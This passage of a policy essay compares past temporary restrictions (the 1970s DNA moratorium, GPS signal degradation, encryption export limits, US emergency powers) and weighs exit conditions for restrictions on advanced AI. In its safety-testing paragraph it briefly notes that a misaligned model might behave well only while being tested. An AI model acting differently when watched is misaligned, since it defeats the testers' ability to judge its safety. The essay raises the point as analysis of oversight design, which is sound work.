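In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as evidence grew that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to survive outside the lab.

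For most of the 1990s, the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so that civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres while military ones stayed accurate. In a 1996 directive, President Bill Clinton promised to end this within ten years and required annual reviews from 2000. By then, other government agencies were broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error, and the military had found ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it everywhere. Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

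Restrictions on strong encryption took longer to end. The United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes, and in the early 1990s generally let companies export software only with keys of up to 40 bits. In 1995, a French student used idle computers to find one of these keys in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and programmers could put the code on the internet. After years of lobbying and lawsuits, the government removed most of the limits in January 2000, though some reporting rules remained. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade encryption.

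Emergency powers show how a restriction can outlast its end date. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by itself, but after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grows during crises and shrinks only part of the way back afterwards, a pattern similar to the policy "ratchet" that Jack Clark fears.

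The DNA moratorium is the best precedent for a temporary restriction that ends because people have dealt with the danger. It is also the precedent least like a restricted release, because the scientists who called for it postponed their own work. Nobody therefore had exclusive use of the technique, and almost everyone under the restriction wanted to resume. A pause in AI development that binds every developer would have the same advantage.

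In the other two cases that ended, the government had an advantage to protect. Its own GPS receivers were better, and its intelligence agencies could read weak encryption more easily. It gave up most of these restrictions once workarounds had made them less useful and businesses were losing money. With GPS, it also had another way to protect its interests. By contrast, a president loses little by renewing an emergency every year, and outsiders cannot work around the emergency.

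These are a few well-known cases, and each had several causes. They suggest that restrictions on AI are more likely to end when outsiders can build a similar system. Open models and foreign competitors now put that kind of pressure on restrictions. But a restriction that ends this way does so because the capability has spread, which may happen before anyone has finished preparing for it.

### Choosing an exit condition

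A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but whoever can renew the restriction can stop it from ending then. If officials have an 80 per cent chance of renewing it each year, it lasts five years on average. If two independent bodies must both agree to renew, and each has the same 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the average falls to 2.8 years. A developer can also wait for the date without doing any safety work. A date is therefore more useful as a default, with the restriction ending then unless someone other than the officials who want to renew it permits an extension.

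When a release depends on evidence from a safety test, the developer can game the test by trying again. If a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the developer submits ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent. A misaligned model might also behave well only while someone is testing it. The testers, for their part, can block a release by adding requirements. A safe model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each test has only a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. The test in the June order is classified, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a dangerous model has passed or a safe one has been blocked.

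A risk ceiling ends the restriction when the estimated danger is low enough, so whoever makes the estimate controls when the restriction ends. Developers know their systems best but want to sell them. Officials may overestimate the danger, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notices a cure that arrives late. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose gives a regulator who cares about society's welfare no reason to abandon it later, but a regulator who wants to keep a powerful system away from political opponents may still have a reason to do so.

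Requiring approval from outsiders reduces the insiders' control if the insiders don't choose or pay the outsiders. The voting rule matters a good deal. Suppose five independent bodies each approve a safe system 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, they almost never approve a dangerous system, but they reject a safe one 41 per cent of the time, and any one body can block approval. If three votes are enough, they reject a safe system less than 1 per cent of the time but approve a dangerous one about 6 per cent of the time. Unanimity is better when approving a dangerous system could do permanent harm, and a majority vote is better when the main danger is that the restriction never ends.

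Public consent has been tried on a small scale. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier DNA experiments at local universities and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council followed this advice in early 1977. The residents had nothing to gain from prolonging the halt. A vote on superintelligence would be harder to organise, because the whole world would bear the risk. Governments could block it by refusing to take part, and whoever worded the question could influence the answer.

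The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It doesn't define either condition. If consensus requires 90 per cent of scientists to agree, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. If it requires only 60 per cent, developers might reach that threshold partly through the many scientists they employ or fund.

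Because the prohibition covers development, no one could legally have a finished system that would let them gain from extending the prohibition. Rivals who are behind could still want to extend it to catch up, and a secret project would gain more the longer everyone else obeyed. Like the developers' pacing proposals, the statement leaves open who should have the system afterwards.
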